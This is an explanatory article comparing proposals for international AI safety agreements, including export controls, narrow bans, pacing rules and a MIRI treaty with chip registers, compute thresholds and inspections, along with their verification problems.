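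| Proposal | How countries would check compliance | What they need first | What its authors concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: talks with China on safety, with export controls kept in place | Not settled; evaluators inside companies would check pacing in democracies | Embedded evaluators, and a way to report incidents to each other | Coordination may be possible only in part, and compliance is hard to verify |
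| Koonin: narrow bans, such as on AI that designs biological weapons or attacks nuclear command systems | Partial checks, such as screening orders for DNA | Shared lists of dangerous sequences | Some countries would cheat, as they have on chemical weapons |
| AI Futures Project: American and Chinese pacing rules | Auditors, plus equipment that monitors what chips are doing | Tested monitoring equipment, and limits on hidden chips | Negotiations would take longer than domestic rules |
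| Scher and colleagues: a global halt until superintelligence can be built safely | A register of chips, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers | The location of existing chips | The political will doesn't exist, and America would give up its lead |

Amodei's plan has met resistance in China. In September he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted cooperation on slowing AI while openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes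 with Chinese open models.

Xiao is right about Anthropic's interest, but cooperation and export controls are compatible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear arms treaties while Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The controls could also give America something to trade, but Amodei wants to keep them during the talks, so it is unclear what China would gain. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents, a modest start that requires little trust between them.

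Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted the most ambitious treaty. The United States and China would lead it and initially make up its executive council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

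Enforcement would begin with the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections, while officials would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would need continuing physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to tell from the chips themselves whether they were training a model or only running one.

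The limit of 16 chips is stricter than it looks. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the monitored level in two weeks but would take about four years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. But if training keeps getting three times more efficient each year, 16 chips will be able to do next year what takes 48 today. To offer the same protection, the limit would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years.

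Scher and colleagues' treaty would therefore also restrict research on better methods. Koonin's objection is strongest here because ideas are easy to hide. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect those who reported violations. That might catch a large secret programme, but it seems unlikely to catch a few researchers with a good idea. It would also give governments a reason to watch scientists who had done nothing wrong.

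The drafters also acknowledge that inspections might leak secrets, governments could abuse the new powers, and the world would go without useful AI. The treaty might fail if a country ran a secret project or refused to join. An agreement between America and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could use other means to stop a violator, which presumably includes sabotage or force. The treaty would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as support grew.

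The treaty design is already weaker than when it was proposed. It relies on preventing anyone from training dangerous systems, but Scher and colleagues warn that once an AI can do a substantial part of AI research, inspectors must also control how people use it. By November 2026, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up the company's research enough to meet the company's own threshold. Under a treaty signed now, inspectors would probably have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be far more intrusive.

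The AI Futures Project would allow development to continue under pacing rules, but its version also needs equipment that doesn't yet exist in a form two hostile governments would trust. The group suggests taps on the connections between chips, which could help reveal what they were doing, along with the run-only data centres that Marsh recommends. Someone would also have to find any chips outside the agreement, which the group calls "dark compute".

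If companies keep adding chips during a long agreement but are barred from using them for AI development, a breakdown could release all that computing power at once, and AI might then advance faster than if nobody had signed. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a government thinking of breaking the agreement would expect to lose its chips.
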